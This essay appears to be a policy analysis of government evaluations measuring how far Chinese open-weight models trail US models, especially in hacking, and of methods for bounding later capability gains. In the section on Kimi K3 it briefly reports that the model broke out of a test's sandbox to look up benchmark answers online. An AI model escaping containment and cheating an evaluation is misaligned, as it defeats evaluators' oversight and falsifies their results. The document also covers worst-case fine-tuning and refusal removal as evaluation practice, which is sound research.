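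CAISI's estimates of the lag, eight months for V4 Pro in May and six for GLM-5.2 in July, aren't directly comparable, so the drop doesn't by itself show that Chinese developers were catching up. The two models scored within about 2 points of each other on seven of the eight tests that both took, yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. GLM-5.2's better hacking results account for part of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from changes to the tests. CAISI dropped ARC-AGI-2, where V4 Pro had trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points, and added ExploitBench.

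Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in programming, given a similar number of tokens. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for programming, but found it well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench, where GLM-5.2 scored 42% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. On SWE-Bench Verified, which is public, the two models were only 4 points apart. V4 Pro shows the same pattern.

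CAISI soon followed this estimate with an assessment of Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, published on September 17 (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*).

### What CAISI held fixed

CAISI needs the same conditions for every model, or the scores would not be comparable. In these two evaluations it kept several things constant:

- It ran the Chinese models' weights as their developers had released them, without further training.
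- On tests where the model works in many steps, it used a plain ReAct loop.
- It allowed 1 million "weighted" tokens per attempt on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond, and 500,000 on SWE-Bench Verified. On ExploitBench, it allowed 300 messages.
- It used the settings that the Chinese developers recommend, with reasoning at its maximum.
- It left in place the refusals that developers had trained into the models.

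CAISI sets its limit in weighted tokens, counting every token the model writes in full, plus 23% of the new tokens it reads and 2% of all the tokens it reads, including rereading. An attempt in which the model writes 300,000 tokens and reads 20 million, 1 million of them new, would count as 300,000 + 230,000 + 400,000, or 930,000 weighted tokens. The limit can therefore allow tens of millions of ordinary tokens. AISI found that some of its cyber tasks became solvable only between 10 million and 50 million tokens, which suggests that a larger budget would also raise some of CAISI's cyber scores. It would not necessarily shorten the lag, because the newest models gained the most from extra tokens in AISI's tests.

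CAISI also set its budget in tokens rather than dollars. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, and was cheaper on five of seven tests. V4 Pro could often have made more attempts under a dollar budget.

The July report's clearest sign that scores depend on test conditions comes from the mathematics prompt. CAISI used a few dozen words from Z.ai that ask for an explanation, an exact answer and a confidence score. Without them, scores were 5–10% lower, a difference larger than most of the gaps between models in mathematics. The effect on the ability score can be larger than these percentages suggest, because the same drop in accuracy changes that score more when accuracy is near 100%. A fall from 98% to 90% cuts the odds of success from 49:1 to 9:1, which lowers the ability score by nearly 300 points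 on that test.

CAISI chose to run GLM-5.2 in a compressed version that stores each weight with 8 bits instead of 16, because Z.ai seems to serve that version to its own customers. CAISI checked that the compressed model could reproduce two of Z.ai's published results.

CAISI tested GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview with their system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off. These tests measure the most the American models can do, which is more than the public can get from them. The Chinese models had no such filters when CAISI ran them on its own servers. Every model kept its trained refusals, which anyone with the model's weights can remove. Removing them would probably add little to GLM-5.2's cyber score, since it refused none of ten ExploitBench tasks.

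None of these choices is unreasonable, but together they mean that CAISI measured the released models in one competent, fairly plain configuration. A Chinese government laboratory could change every one of those choices.

### The critics, and CAISI's reasons

Two weeks after the V4 Pro estimate, Brand and Lambert's *Latest open artifacts (#21)* (2026) attributed the large Elo gap to the same three tests and identified a problem with each. CAISI had run V4 Pro on only part of CTF-Archive-Diamond and estimated the rest with its statistical model. PortBench is private, so outsiders can't check it. On ARC-AGI-2, CAISI calculated the score differently from the public leaderboard. Under CAISI's weights, these three tests account for half of the total across the nine it ran on V4 Pro.

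CAISI responds to the charge that it cherry-picked tests by saying it committed to the whole set before seeing the results. It says it wants private tests because developers can't train on questions they have never seen, and it describes PortBench and ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set as uncontaminated. But privacy also prevents outsiders from checking the results, and CAISI has promised only a fuller description of PortBench. Leaked questions are unlikely to fully explain why the gap varies between tests, since CTF-Archive-Diamond, which the July report lists as public, showed as large a gap as the private tests.

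The partial run on CTF-Archive-Diamond is a smaller worry. Item response theory is designed partly to fill in missing results, although V4 Pro's cyber score does rest on fewer tasks than the other models' scores. The number of models may matter more. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) simulated 18,000 test conditions and found that some common ways of fitting item response models gave unreliable rankings when there were few AI models or their abilities were unevenly spread. They did not examine CAISI's fit, which used 35 models, far fewer than the number of students who take a typical exam. CAISI said in May that it would publish a fuller account of its method.

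Brand and Lambert also object to the plain loop and the fixed token budget. Developers train their models in scaffolds such as Claude Code, so a test without them may miss much of what the models can do. As an example, they cite Bun, a program for running JavaScript, which was ported to another programming language with a million lines of changes, although porting tests suggest that models can't do such work. They want testers to give every model its preferred scaffold and its own prompts. That would probably raise the scores, but it isn't clear that the lag would shrink. METR found that Opus 4.5 did no better in Claude Code than in a plain loop, and where better scaffolds do help, they sometimes help the American models more. Brand thinks open models are closer to the closed ones than Lambert does.

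Brand and Lambert also argue that a different index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows a much steadier gap. By their reading, it puts open models 3 to 7 months behind ever since R1, whereas CAISI's chart shows the gap widening. Both use item response theory, but the Epoch index estimates one difficulty for each benchmark, as Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains, while CAISI estimates one for each task. Epoch AI's own summaries give an average gap of 3 months and about 7 points in an earlier version, and 4 months and 8 points for the period since January 2026. That increase is slight, and much smaller than the one in CAISI's chart.

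Others have measured the lag in different ways. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, uses METR's data on the length of task a model can complete (*The State of Open Source AI*, 2026). Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the time between the release of an open model's weights and the release of the first public closed model to score as high. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, uses Epoch AI's separate index for cyber skills.

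| Source | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | V4 Pro, five domains | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, all domains | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, cyber only | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models since January 2026, average | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka | Several leading open-weight models at launch | Roughly 2 to 6 months |
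| Barry | GLM-5.3, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |

CAISI's estimate of V4 Pro's lag is the longest, but CAISI doesn't always make Chinese models look worse than other testers do. Its estimate of GLM-5.2's lag in cyber skills is shorter than the lag Epoch AI's index gives for the newer GLM-5.3.

Some of the spread comes from how people define a lag. Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's general index. Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025, and GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August. Both are within 2 points of K2.6, well inside the index's margin of error. Counting from Gemini 3 Pro gives a lag of five months, while counting from GPT-5 gives eight. Raschka requires the older model to have matched or beaten the newer model's score, while CAISI looks for a model of similar ability, so the two could disagree by months even with identical test results.

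Projecting a lag into the future is even riskier. In the summer of 2026, Dborin's *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* showed that the gap would close completely on that date if the trend on one popular index continued, while the average gap across 18 benchmarks stayed flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka found the best open-weight model 93 days behind.

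All of these lags compare released models, and a release date shows only when a company decided to publish. Developers on both sides have stronger models they haven't released. DeepSeek, for example, used a then-unreleased model from the R1 series to help train V3.

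## How fast an estimate goes out of date: Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

An accurate estimate of a released model can also go out of date when the developer releases a better one. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of its hacking skills a week later. On October 23, three months after the assessment, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro, which solved four-fifths of the tasks on Moonshot's own hacking test, up from a third for K3.

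### The July assessment

The agencies tested K3 on ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It measures how far a model gets towards a working attack on each of 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. An early stage is crashing the program. Later stages are reading and writing its memory at will, and then taking control of what it does next. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, a full exploit that lets the attacker run any code on the target.

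NIST reported that K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2, previously the strongest open-weight model in hacking, scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. K3 produced no full exploits on the 41 tasks, so its whole score came from partial progress. The leading American models averaged 20 full exploits.

On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps with a budget of 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 averaged 11 steps, and the best American models averaged 28.5. K3 finished the whole network in one of its ten attempts, while the strongest American models finished it in six or seven. With only ten attempts, K3's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%.

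The agencies called these results preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited them to a few tests. They calculated its overall cyber score with CAISI's usual method, but from ExploitBench alone, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. ExploitBench scores are also somewhat noisy. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% two weeks earlier, 3 points lower than in the joint assessment, and K3 led GLM-5.2 by only 8 points.

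### What Moonshot changed

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as "a post-trained version of Kimi K3" that had substantially more post-training compute. Most of the change was reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, also says that Moonshot used K3 as the base and replaced some of its attention layers with sparse ones, much as DeepSeek had done for V3.2.

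It is unclear whether Moonshot started from the finished K3 or from an earlier saved version of it. The launch post also gave no figures for computing power, as Maier (2026) points out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, so it does not allow the comparison with the cost of pre-training that DeepSeek's figures allow for R1.

Maier also summarises Moonshot's account of the model's hacking skills, which improved steadily as post-training grew. Moonshot traced them to security data in mid-training, a stage of extra training between pre-training and reinforcement learning, and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. Before publishing the weights, Moonshot removed the security data from both stages and kept the general programming tasks. It said it did not want open weights to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026).

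*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that K3 solved 33.3% of the tasks on Moonshot's hacking test. The released version of K3.1 Pro solved 81.0%. Another version, trained without the cuts to its hacking skills and never released to the public, solved 90.5%.

The drop may also be smaller than it looks. Moonshot published a fourth score, 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, and all four scores match whole numbers of tasks out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18). The test therefore probably had 21 tasks, or a small multiple of 21. If it had 21, removing the security data lowered the model's score by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The rise from K3 to K3.1 Pro was ten tasks, which is very unlikely to be chance.

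### Why the July and October scores don't fit together

K3 scored 32% on the agencies' test and 33% on Moonshot's. An analyst might therefore treat the two tests as equivalent, set K3.1 Pro's 81% beside the American average of 76% from July, and conclude that Moonshot had overtaken the American companies. But the tests measure different things:

| | ExploitBench, July | Moonshot's test, October |
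|---|---|---|
| Who ran it | AISI and CAISI | Moonshot |
| Software attacked | V8 | Several programs, including the Linux kernel and Node.js |
| What earns credit | Each stage towards a full exploit | Only a full exploit |
| Attempts per task | Apparently one | Up to three |
| K3 | 32%, with no full exploits | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro | No published result | 81.0% |

K3 produced a full exploit on a third of Moonshot's tasks and on none of the agencies'. Moonshot's tasks may have been easier, or its settings may have brought out more of the model's ability. Moonshot gave the model the program's source code, a short hint and three attempts. Extra attempts can raise a score greatly, so a score of 81% in three attempts corresponds to between 43% and 81% in one, depending on how much the tasks vary in difficulty. K3's 33% corresponds to between 13% and 33%.

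The scaffold and token budget in Moonshot's hacking test are also unclear. Maier reports that Moonshot ran most of its launch benchmarks inside Claude Code with reasoning set to maximum, but it may have run the hacking test differently.

No government appears to have published a test of K3.1 Pro by early December 2026. Moonshot published the weights in early November, so the agencies could run it on ExploitBench. Until someone runs that test, nobody can say how K3.1 Pro would have done in the July assessment.

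### Whether K3 was already better than it looked

The agencies may have underestimated K3, and its weights may already have held much of the ability that appeared in October. A few results suggest this. K3 finished The Last Ones once, so its average of 17 steps understates what it could do on a good run. It also produced full exploits under Moonshot's conditions. Constantin recalls that in August it broke out of a test's sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, to look up a benchmark's answers online.

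Irregular, the company that had worked with AISI on token budgets, tested a copy of K3 on its own machines, which avoided the agencies' hosting problem. Its paper *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a task in CyScenarioBench, a set of long attack scenarios on which every publicly tested model had scored zero at the end of 2025. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest set, which involves finding new flaws in real software. Irregular therefore placed K3 where the agencies had, above GLM-5.2 and clearly below the best American models. I think this supports the July assessment.

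Better testing also can't explain much of K3.1 Pro's large gain over K3 on Moonshot's own test, because Moonshot presumably ran both models under the same conditions.

More attempts might have narrowed the difference. If K3 had a 13% chance on every task, about 13 attempts at each would have brought it to 81%, though it may have had no chance on many of them. Moonshot's test is private, but anyone with enough chips could run K3 many times on ExploitBench and see whether it produces full exploits. If it did, the July estimate was too low on the day the agencies published it, and the remedy would be to test with more attempts, larger budgets and several scaffolds.

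### What further training added

Most of the evidence suggests that Moonshot's extra training added the ability. The two models share a base, the second had much more post-training, and its hacking skills grew along with the training. There is also some independent evidence of general improvement. Agent Arena, a leaderboard that estimates how models perform in real users' sessions, rated K3 at 0.9% above the average model and K3.1 Pro at 5.1% above it, according to 问舟. That ranking is weak evidence about hacking, for which the only figures are Moonshot's.

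K3.1 Pro scored 48 points higher than K3 on the hacking test, but only about 5 points higher on Moonshot's test of long programming tasks (61.2% against 55.95%). The tests differ in difficulty, so the two gains aren't strictly comparable. But an analyst who had followed only the programming score would have had little reason to expect such a large change in hacking.

The Decoder suggested in July why K3 was much weaker at hacking than at other work. Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so those outputs would contain few examples of hacking. If so, further training could fill the gap. Moonshot's comparison of two versions fits this theory only partly. K3.1 Pro reached 81% even after the company had removed the security data, so most of the improvement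 seems to have come from general programming practice.

The other Chinese model in the July comparison improved in a similar way. Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by scaling up the fine-tuning recipe it had used for GLM-5.2, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 scored higher than any other model on CyberGym, a benchmark for finding and reproducing software flaws. Z.ai delayed releasing the weights because of the risk.

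Outsiders can also add hacking skills. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) describes how an independent team of seven further trained three open-weight models, raising their success rates by an average of 24% on CyberGym and 10% on hacking puzzles. These gains are much smaller than those Moonshot reported, but the team had far fewer resources, and Moonshot cannot prevent others from doing the same to K3 or K3.1 Pro.

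If further training added the ability, the July estimate was right about K3 but an incomplete guide to what Moonshot would soon have. The agencies would have needed to forecast how much more training Moonshot could do in the following months and how much hacking skill that training would add, and better elicitation would not have helped them do that.

### An improved model or a successor

K3.1 Pro is also a new product, with a new name and new weights. As with DeepSeek's V3, copies of the original did not change, so the October release did not affect the July estimate of what K3 itself can do.

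The analyst's question matters more than whether K3.1 Pro is called an improved K3 or a successor. A company that wants to know whether attackers using K3 can get into its network still needs the July assessment. A government that wants to know the best hacking model anyone can download needed a new answer by early November, and perhaps earlier, because DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored higher than K3.1 Pro on Moonshot's test. A government estimating what Moonshot itself could do, or could hand to the Chinese state, should look at the 90.5% version, which Moonshot presumably still has.

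One useful way to tell a successor from an improvement to the same model is to ask whether someone with only the old weights could have made the change. In principle, someone could have done so with K3, since Moonshot worked from the same base and reinforcement learning is a well-known method. In practice, very few organisations could have repeated the work, because K3.1 Pro's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes at ordinary precision and Moonshot used a great deal of post-training compute. For everyone else, K3.1 Pro was effectively a successor that only Moonshot could supply.

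When Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro, analysts learned that the July figures no longer described its best model and could rerun the tests. Analysts get no such notice when an organisation trains K3 further in private. Outsiders know about the version of K3.1 Pro that kept its security data only because Moonshot chose to publish the comparison.

### How much of the July estimate survived

The July assessment of the best Chinese hacking model was out of date within three months, but its estimate of the gap between Chinese and American models may have held longer. According to Maier, Moonshot says K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If so, K3.1 Pro had not caught up with some models that were already available when the agencies tested K3. The Decoder reports that before the K3 assessment, AISI had put open models four to seven months behind closed ones,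 so a lag of three months or a little more would be a modest change.

Converting Moonshot's scores to CAISI's Elo scale gives a rough check. Going from 7 of 21 tasks to 17 multiplies the odds of success by 8.5, which equals a gain of about 370 points. In CAISI's May figures, the American frontier took about six and a half months to gain that much. Three months passed between the assessment and K3.1 Pro, so Moonshot would have narrowed its lag by about three and a half months. Subtracting that from AISI's range would leave a lag of two weeks to three and a half months, and Moonshot's own claim fits only the upper end.

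I wouldn't put much weight on this calculation. It treats a whole test as a single task, assumes that American models improve at hacking as quickly as they do overall, and depends on a private test that Moonshot ran on its own model. Running K3.1 Pro on ExploitBench, under the same conditions as K3 and the American models from July, would give a much better answer.

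## Attempts to set a ceiling on later gains

Every model has a ceiling on how much it can improve after release. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, will never match GPT-4 at competitive programming, however good its scaffold. But in July 2026, nobody outside Moonshot could have said how much hacking skill another three months of training would add to Kimi K3. An analyst needs to know whether anyone can estimate a recent model's ceiling closely enough to be useful. Researchers, AI companies and think tanks have tried by forecasting later gains, leaving safety margins, fine-tuning a model to test the worst case, and counting chips.

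### Forecasting the gains

In March 2024, Lifland, Becker and Campos, in *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, tried to turn the survey by Davidson and colleagues into a yearly rate. They wanted to know how much a model would improve if its weights became public and other people kept finding new techniques for it. They listed 19 techniques from 2020 to 2023, with the compute-equivalent gain of each (how many times more training compute would bring the same improvement). They then took four steps:

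1. They adjusted each gain, by judgement, to fit an imaginary "average task". For example, they put the gain from teaching a model to use a web browser at 20 for question answering, but cut it to 8 because it helps less with other work.
2. They kept a running total for each of the survey's five types of technique. A new technique often repeats part of what older ones do, so they shrank its gain by raising it to a power between 0 and 1. Toolformer's gain of 7, raised to the power 0.3, became 1.8, which lifted the total for tools from 9 to 16.
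3. They combined the five totals with a similar discount.
4. They plotted the combined gain against time and fitted a line.

The formula for the third step is

G = C₀ × C₁^0.6 × C₂^0.36 × C₃^0.22 × C₄^0.13

where C₀ is the largest of the five totals, C₁ the next largest, and so on. By October 2023 the totals were 169, 161, 45, 44 and 16. Simply multiplying them would give a combined gain of about 860 million, while the formula gives about 45,000.

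The fitted line rose tenfold a year. On this estimate, a model would perform a year after release as if it had been trained with ten times as much compute. But the result depends heavily on the discount of 0.6, which Lifland and colleagues chose by judgement. With other values they considered defensible, from 0.3 to 0.8, the yearly factor ranged from 4 to 40, which compounds to between 16 and 1,600 over two years.

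Lifland and colleagues asked readers not to take the tenfold figure too seriously, and gave several reasons. Researchers had published almost no experiments that combined many techniques on one model. The data came from different models, so the trend mixes techniques that would help an old model with techniques that only help newer, larger ones. Developers were using more computing power for enhancements each year, which inflates the trend, but the list left out techniques whose gains nobody had measured, which lowers it. The team guessed that these last two errors roughly cancel out.

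Lifland and colleagues, who gave the GPT-2 example, expected diminishing returns on any one model. But researchers usually move on to newer models before the returns run out, so published results rarely show where an older model's improvement would have stopped.

Later events fit the forecast only loosely. Epoch AI estimated the gain from reasoning training, the method behind DeepSeek's R1, at about 10, or a year's worth of progress at the central rate. But R1 came out only a month after V3, so an analyst who had applied the forecast to V3 in December 2024 might have got the size of the gain about right and the timing badly wrong.

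### Estimating the ceiling from thousands of models

Another way to set a ceiling is to look at the best scores anyone has achieved from a given amount of pre-training, regardless of technique. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used results from thousands of open-weight models, including about 2,400 that they tested themselves. For each benchmark, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of post-trained models exceed at each level of pre-training compute. This curve rises with compute and then levels off. For a model pre-trained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the ceiling was 42% on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and 54% on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition questions.

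Ceilings fitted to older models still held for newer ones on four of the six benchmarks. The ceiling for mathematics kept rising, and the one for following instructions was less stable than the other four. Post-training also raised scores in mathematics far more than on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge. DeepSeek's models showed the same pattern in 2025, when their mathematics scores rose sharply but their recall of facts barely improved.

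This suggests that some abilities have a fairly stable limit and others don't. A rival that wants its model to know more about the world probably needs a new pre-training run, which takes a lot of chips. Hacking and programming, the skills that worry governments most, are probably more like mathematics, since a program can check the results and reinforcement learning works well. Zhang and colleagues did not test hacking, though.

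Even the stable ceilings describe only the methods used so far. If someone finds a much better way to train models, the old curve will be too low, and researchers will learn this when new models beat it. The tests also ran under one fixed set of conditions, so the ceilings leave out any gains from better scaffolds, better tools or larger token budgets.

In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 scored 59% on GPQA and R1, made from the same base, scored 72%, both well above the 42% ceiling. V3's size and training data imply a pre-training run of about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per active weight per token. That is about three times the compute behind the ceiling, which accounts for some of the difference. Much of the rest probably comes from how the tests were run, and a rival state can run its models however it likes.

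### Safety margins

Davidson and colleagues proposed that developers leave a safety buffer for later gains they cannot predict precisely. One way is to make a danger test easier to "pass". In 2023, Anthropic counted a dangerous task as passed if the model succeeded in as few as 10% of attempts, and treated the danger threshold as met if the model passed half the tasks. Davidson and colleagues add that a developer can use a smaller buffer if it monitors how customers use the model and can cut off risky uses. A company that has published its model's weights cannot do this, and neither can a foreign government.

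Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, required tests to leave room for a sixfold rise in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. At the tenfold yearly rate in the 2024 forecast, later enhancements would use up that margin in about 9 months. The margin would last about 16 months at the forecast's slowest rate and about 6 months at its fastest.

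Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin after a year. The October 2024 version of its policy asked instead for informal estimates of how further research would affect the model's results. In its review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one field to establish the margin, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". Some tests had also lacked basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model make several attempts.

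The early policies also had rules about when to test again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the version in force from May of that year, required a full assessment if a preliminary check found either a fourfold rise in effective compute, as judged by automatic tests in the risky fields, or six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and elicitation methods. Anthropic counted the six months by the calendar because it had no better way to measure the improvement. It had lengthened the interval from three months because its staff were rushing the tests.

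The two conditions are roughly consistent with the 2024 forecast, since half a year at a tenfold yearly rate is a gain of about 3.2 times. But a schedule only limits how long a wrong estimate can stand and doesn't set a ceiling on later gains. Six months can also be too long, since just three months after the AISI and CAISI assessment, Moonshot replaced K3 with a model that was much better at hacking.

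Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July 8, has no fourfold trigger and no numerical buffer. The company promises a report on the risks of all its public models every three to six months. It also promises a separate analysis when it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, and within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. The regular reports still cover older models, but the company uses its own judgement about how much has changed.

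The consequences of crossing a threshold have also changed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations by itself, because a pause by one careful developer could leave the least careful ones in the lead.

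Other companies had promised less. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the safety policies of 12 developers on 65 criteria, drawing on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median was 17% for the part on danger thresholds, where the reviewers wanted to see safety margins. A company that copied the best answer to every question in that part would have scored only 39%, the lowest such figure for any part of the review.

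These grades cover much more than later gains, and they measure what the companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do. Stelling and colleagues also found that some commitments had weakened over time without a clear justification. The industry has no tested margin for later gains that a government could adopt.

### Training a model for the worst case

Testers can also try to produce the later gains themselves. Before OpenAI published its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers fine-tuned a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it, focusing on biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). They assumed an attacker who had expert staff, good training software, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They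 also removed the model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests.

The fine-tuned model remained weaker overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk. In biology, training improved the scores substantially, partly because the model no longer refused to answer. It was generally the best open-weight model on those tests, but usually by a small margin. In hacking, the improvement was small enough to be due to chance. Neither the fine-tuned model nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to raise the model's hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

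This seems to conflict with Moonshot's experience, where more training raised K3's success rate on a hacking test from a third of the tasks to four-fifths. The most likely explanation is that K3 had more room to improve than gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues point out that gpt-oss had extensive reinforcement learning before release. Most of its failures in hacking came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, and more practice at hacking puzzles did little to fix them. Moonshot had far more post-training left to do, and most of K3.1 Pro's improvement seems to have come from general programming practice. A small gain for one model is therefore weak evidence about another, unless both had a similar amount of training before release.

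Wallace and colleagues list reasons why their figure may be too low. Their training data was fairly small and had gaps, and their scaffolds were simple. More pre-training might have added knowledge that OpenAI had filtered out of the original data. Their comparison with other open-weight models was also uneven, because they did not fine-tune those models for the worst case.

A government has two further reasons to be cautious. A state can spend much more than the attacker the study assumed, and may be able to pre-train its own model. The study also used methods from mid-2025, and an attacker starting with gpt-oss today would have better ones. Later that year, DeepSeek trained its own models on a large number of agent tasks, which reduced the kind of general weaknesses that had held gpt-oss back.

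A worst-case test yields a lower bound, but a much better one than an ordinary test. If a skilled team with a large budget tries hard and gains little, a huge gain from the same methods is unlikely. That is evidence about the next few months, provided nobody finds a better method. CAISI's published estimates of V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 include no such test, because CAISI ran both models without further training.

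### Counting the chips

Fine-tuning and large token budgets both need chips, and a big data centre is hard to hide. Epoch AI estimates the size of such sites from satellite images, the cooling equipment on their roofs and grounds, company statements, and chip availability. Its *Huawei Horinger* (2026) covers one of the largest in China, a site in Inner Mongolia that had the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips in November 2026 and drew about 170 megawatts. Epoch AI expects the site to reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that this measure is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic divided by that of an H100.

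Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has about 7% of the computing power of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest site in the world. Horinger draws nearly a fifth as much electricity, but Huawei's chips do less computation per watt.

A gap this large sounds like a ceiling. But the jobs that improve a released model are small compared with even the smaller site. DeepSeek's published figures and the rental price it assumed, $2 per chip-hour, allow a rough calculation:

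| Job | Chip-hours | Time if 81,000 chips shared it perfectly |
|---|---|---|
| Turning the V3 base model into R1 | 147,000 | About 2 hours |
| All of V3's final training run | 2,788,000 | About 34 hours |
| A $10 million fine-tuning project | 5,000,000 | About 62 hours |

The real times would be much longer. Training jobs don't divide perfectly among so many chips, and R1's two main runs took about 12 days in total on 512 chips. Chinese chips also come with buggy, poorly documented software, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, but says they can train on domestic ones at extra cost. V3 is two years old, and newer models need more compute. Even if the real times are ten times those in the table, a state could fine-tune a model like V3 many times a year at one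 site.

Single runs cost even less, at $85 for each of AISI's runs of 100 million tokens with Claude Opus. If price is a rough guide to the computing power used, a day of Horinger's computing time would be enough for about 45,000 such attempts at a simulated network attack. Colossus 2 could manage about 14 times as many in the same time. If both states wanted to break into a particular network, each would have enough computing power to run as many tokens as would help a model.

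The difference between the two states appears when they have many tasks. The state with 14 times the chips can run 14 times as many attempts, or the same number with 14 times the tokens each. A 14-fold increase in the token budget is about 3.8 doublings, and each doubling adds a roughly constant amount to the success rate. In AISI's hypothetical example, where each doubling adds 5.4 points, the larger budget would add about 20 points on every task. But to get that gain, the state with more chips would have to give up running more attempts than the other.

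Hardware therefore limits how much a rival can do at once far more than how well its model can do a single task. It also limits the size of the next pre-training run and the number of experiments the rival's engineers can run to find better methods. These limits should slow later gains, especially as post-training grows towards the scale of pre-training, but it is hard to say by how much, because DeepSeek did its 2025 work with modest resources.

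The stock of chips can also change quickly. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia in 2026 has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) as Huawei, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each unit of it. Epoch AI expects the memory gap to shrink to 11 times by 2028 and the gap in computing power per unit to grow to 9 times. Multiplying the two gaps gives Nvidia about 200 times Huawei's output in 2026 and about 100 times in 2028.

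US export decisions could affect China's computing power more than Huawei's chip production does. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if the United States exported three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026, China would gain more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. An estimate of China's computing power based on domestic production would then be out of date as soon as the chips arrived.

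Analysts also know much less about how the chips are used than about how many there are. A satellite image of Horinger looks the same whether the site is used to answer customers' questions or to train a military version of an open-weight model. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without something like a rule that makes sellers identify their customers.

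### Open-weight and closed rivals

A state can use all of these methods on a rival's open-weight model, but only some of them, and less well, on a closed one.

| Method | Rival's open-weight model | Rival's closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | Possible, and the analyst can check it by adding techniques to the actual model | Possible only from the developer's past releases and a guess at its pre-training compute |
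| Safety margin and re-testing | Possible on any schedule, with the newest scaffolds | Possible while the developer offers access, but safeguards may hide some abilities |
| Worst-case fine-tuning | Possible for a state with enough chips and skilled staff | Not possible without the weights, apart from any limited fine-tuning that the developer sells |
| Counting chips | Limits what the rival state can do, but not others who download the model | Limits what the rival state can do, and needs no access to the model |

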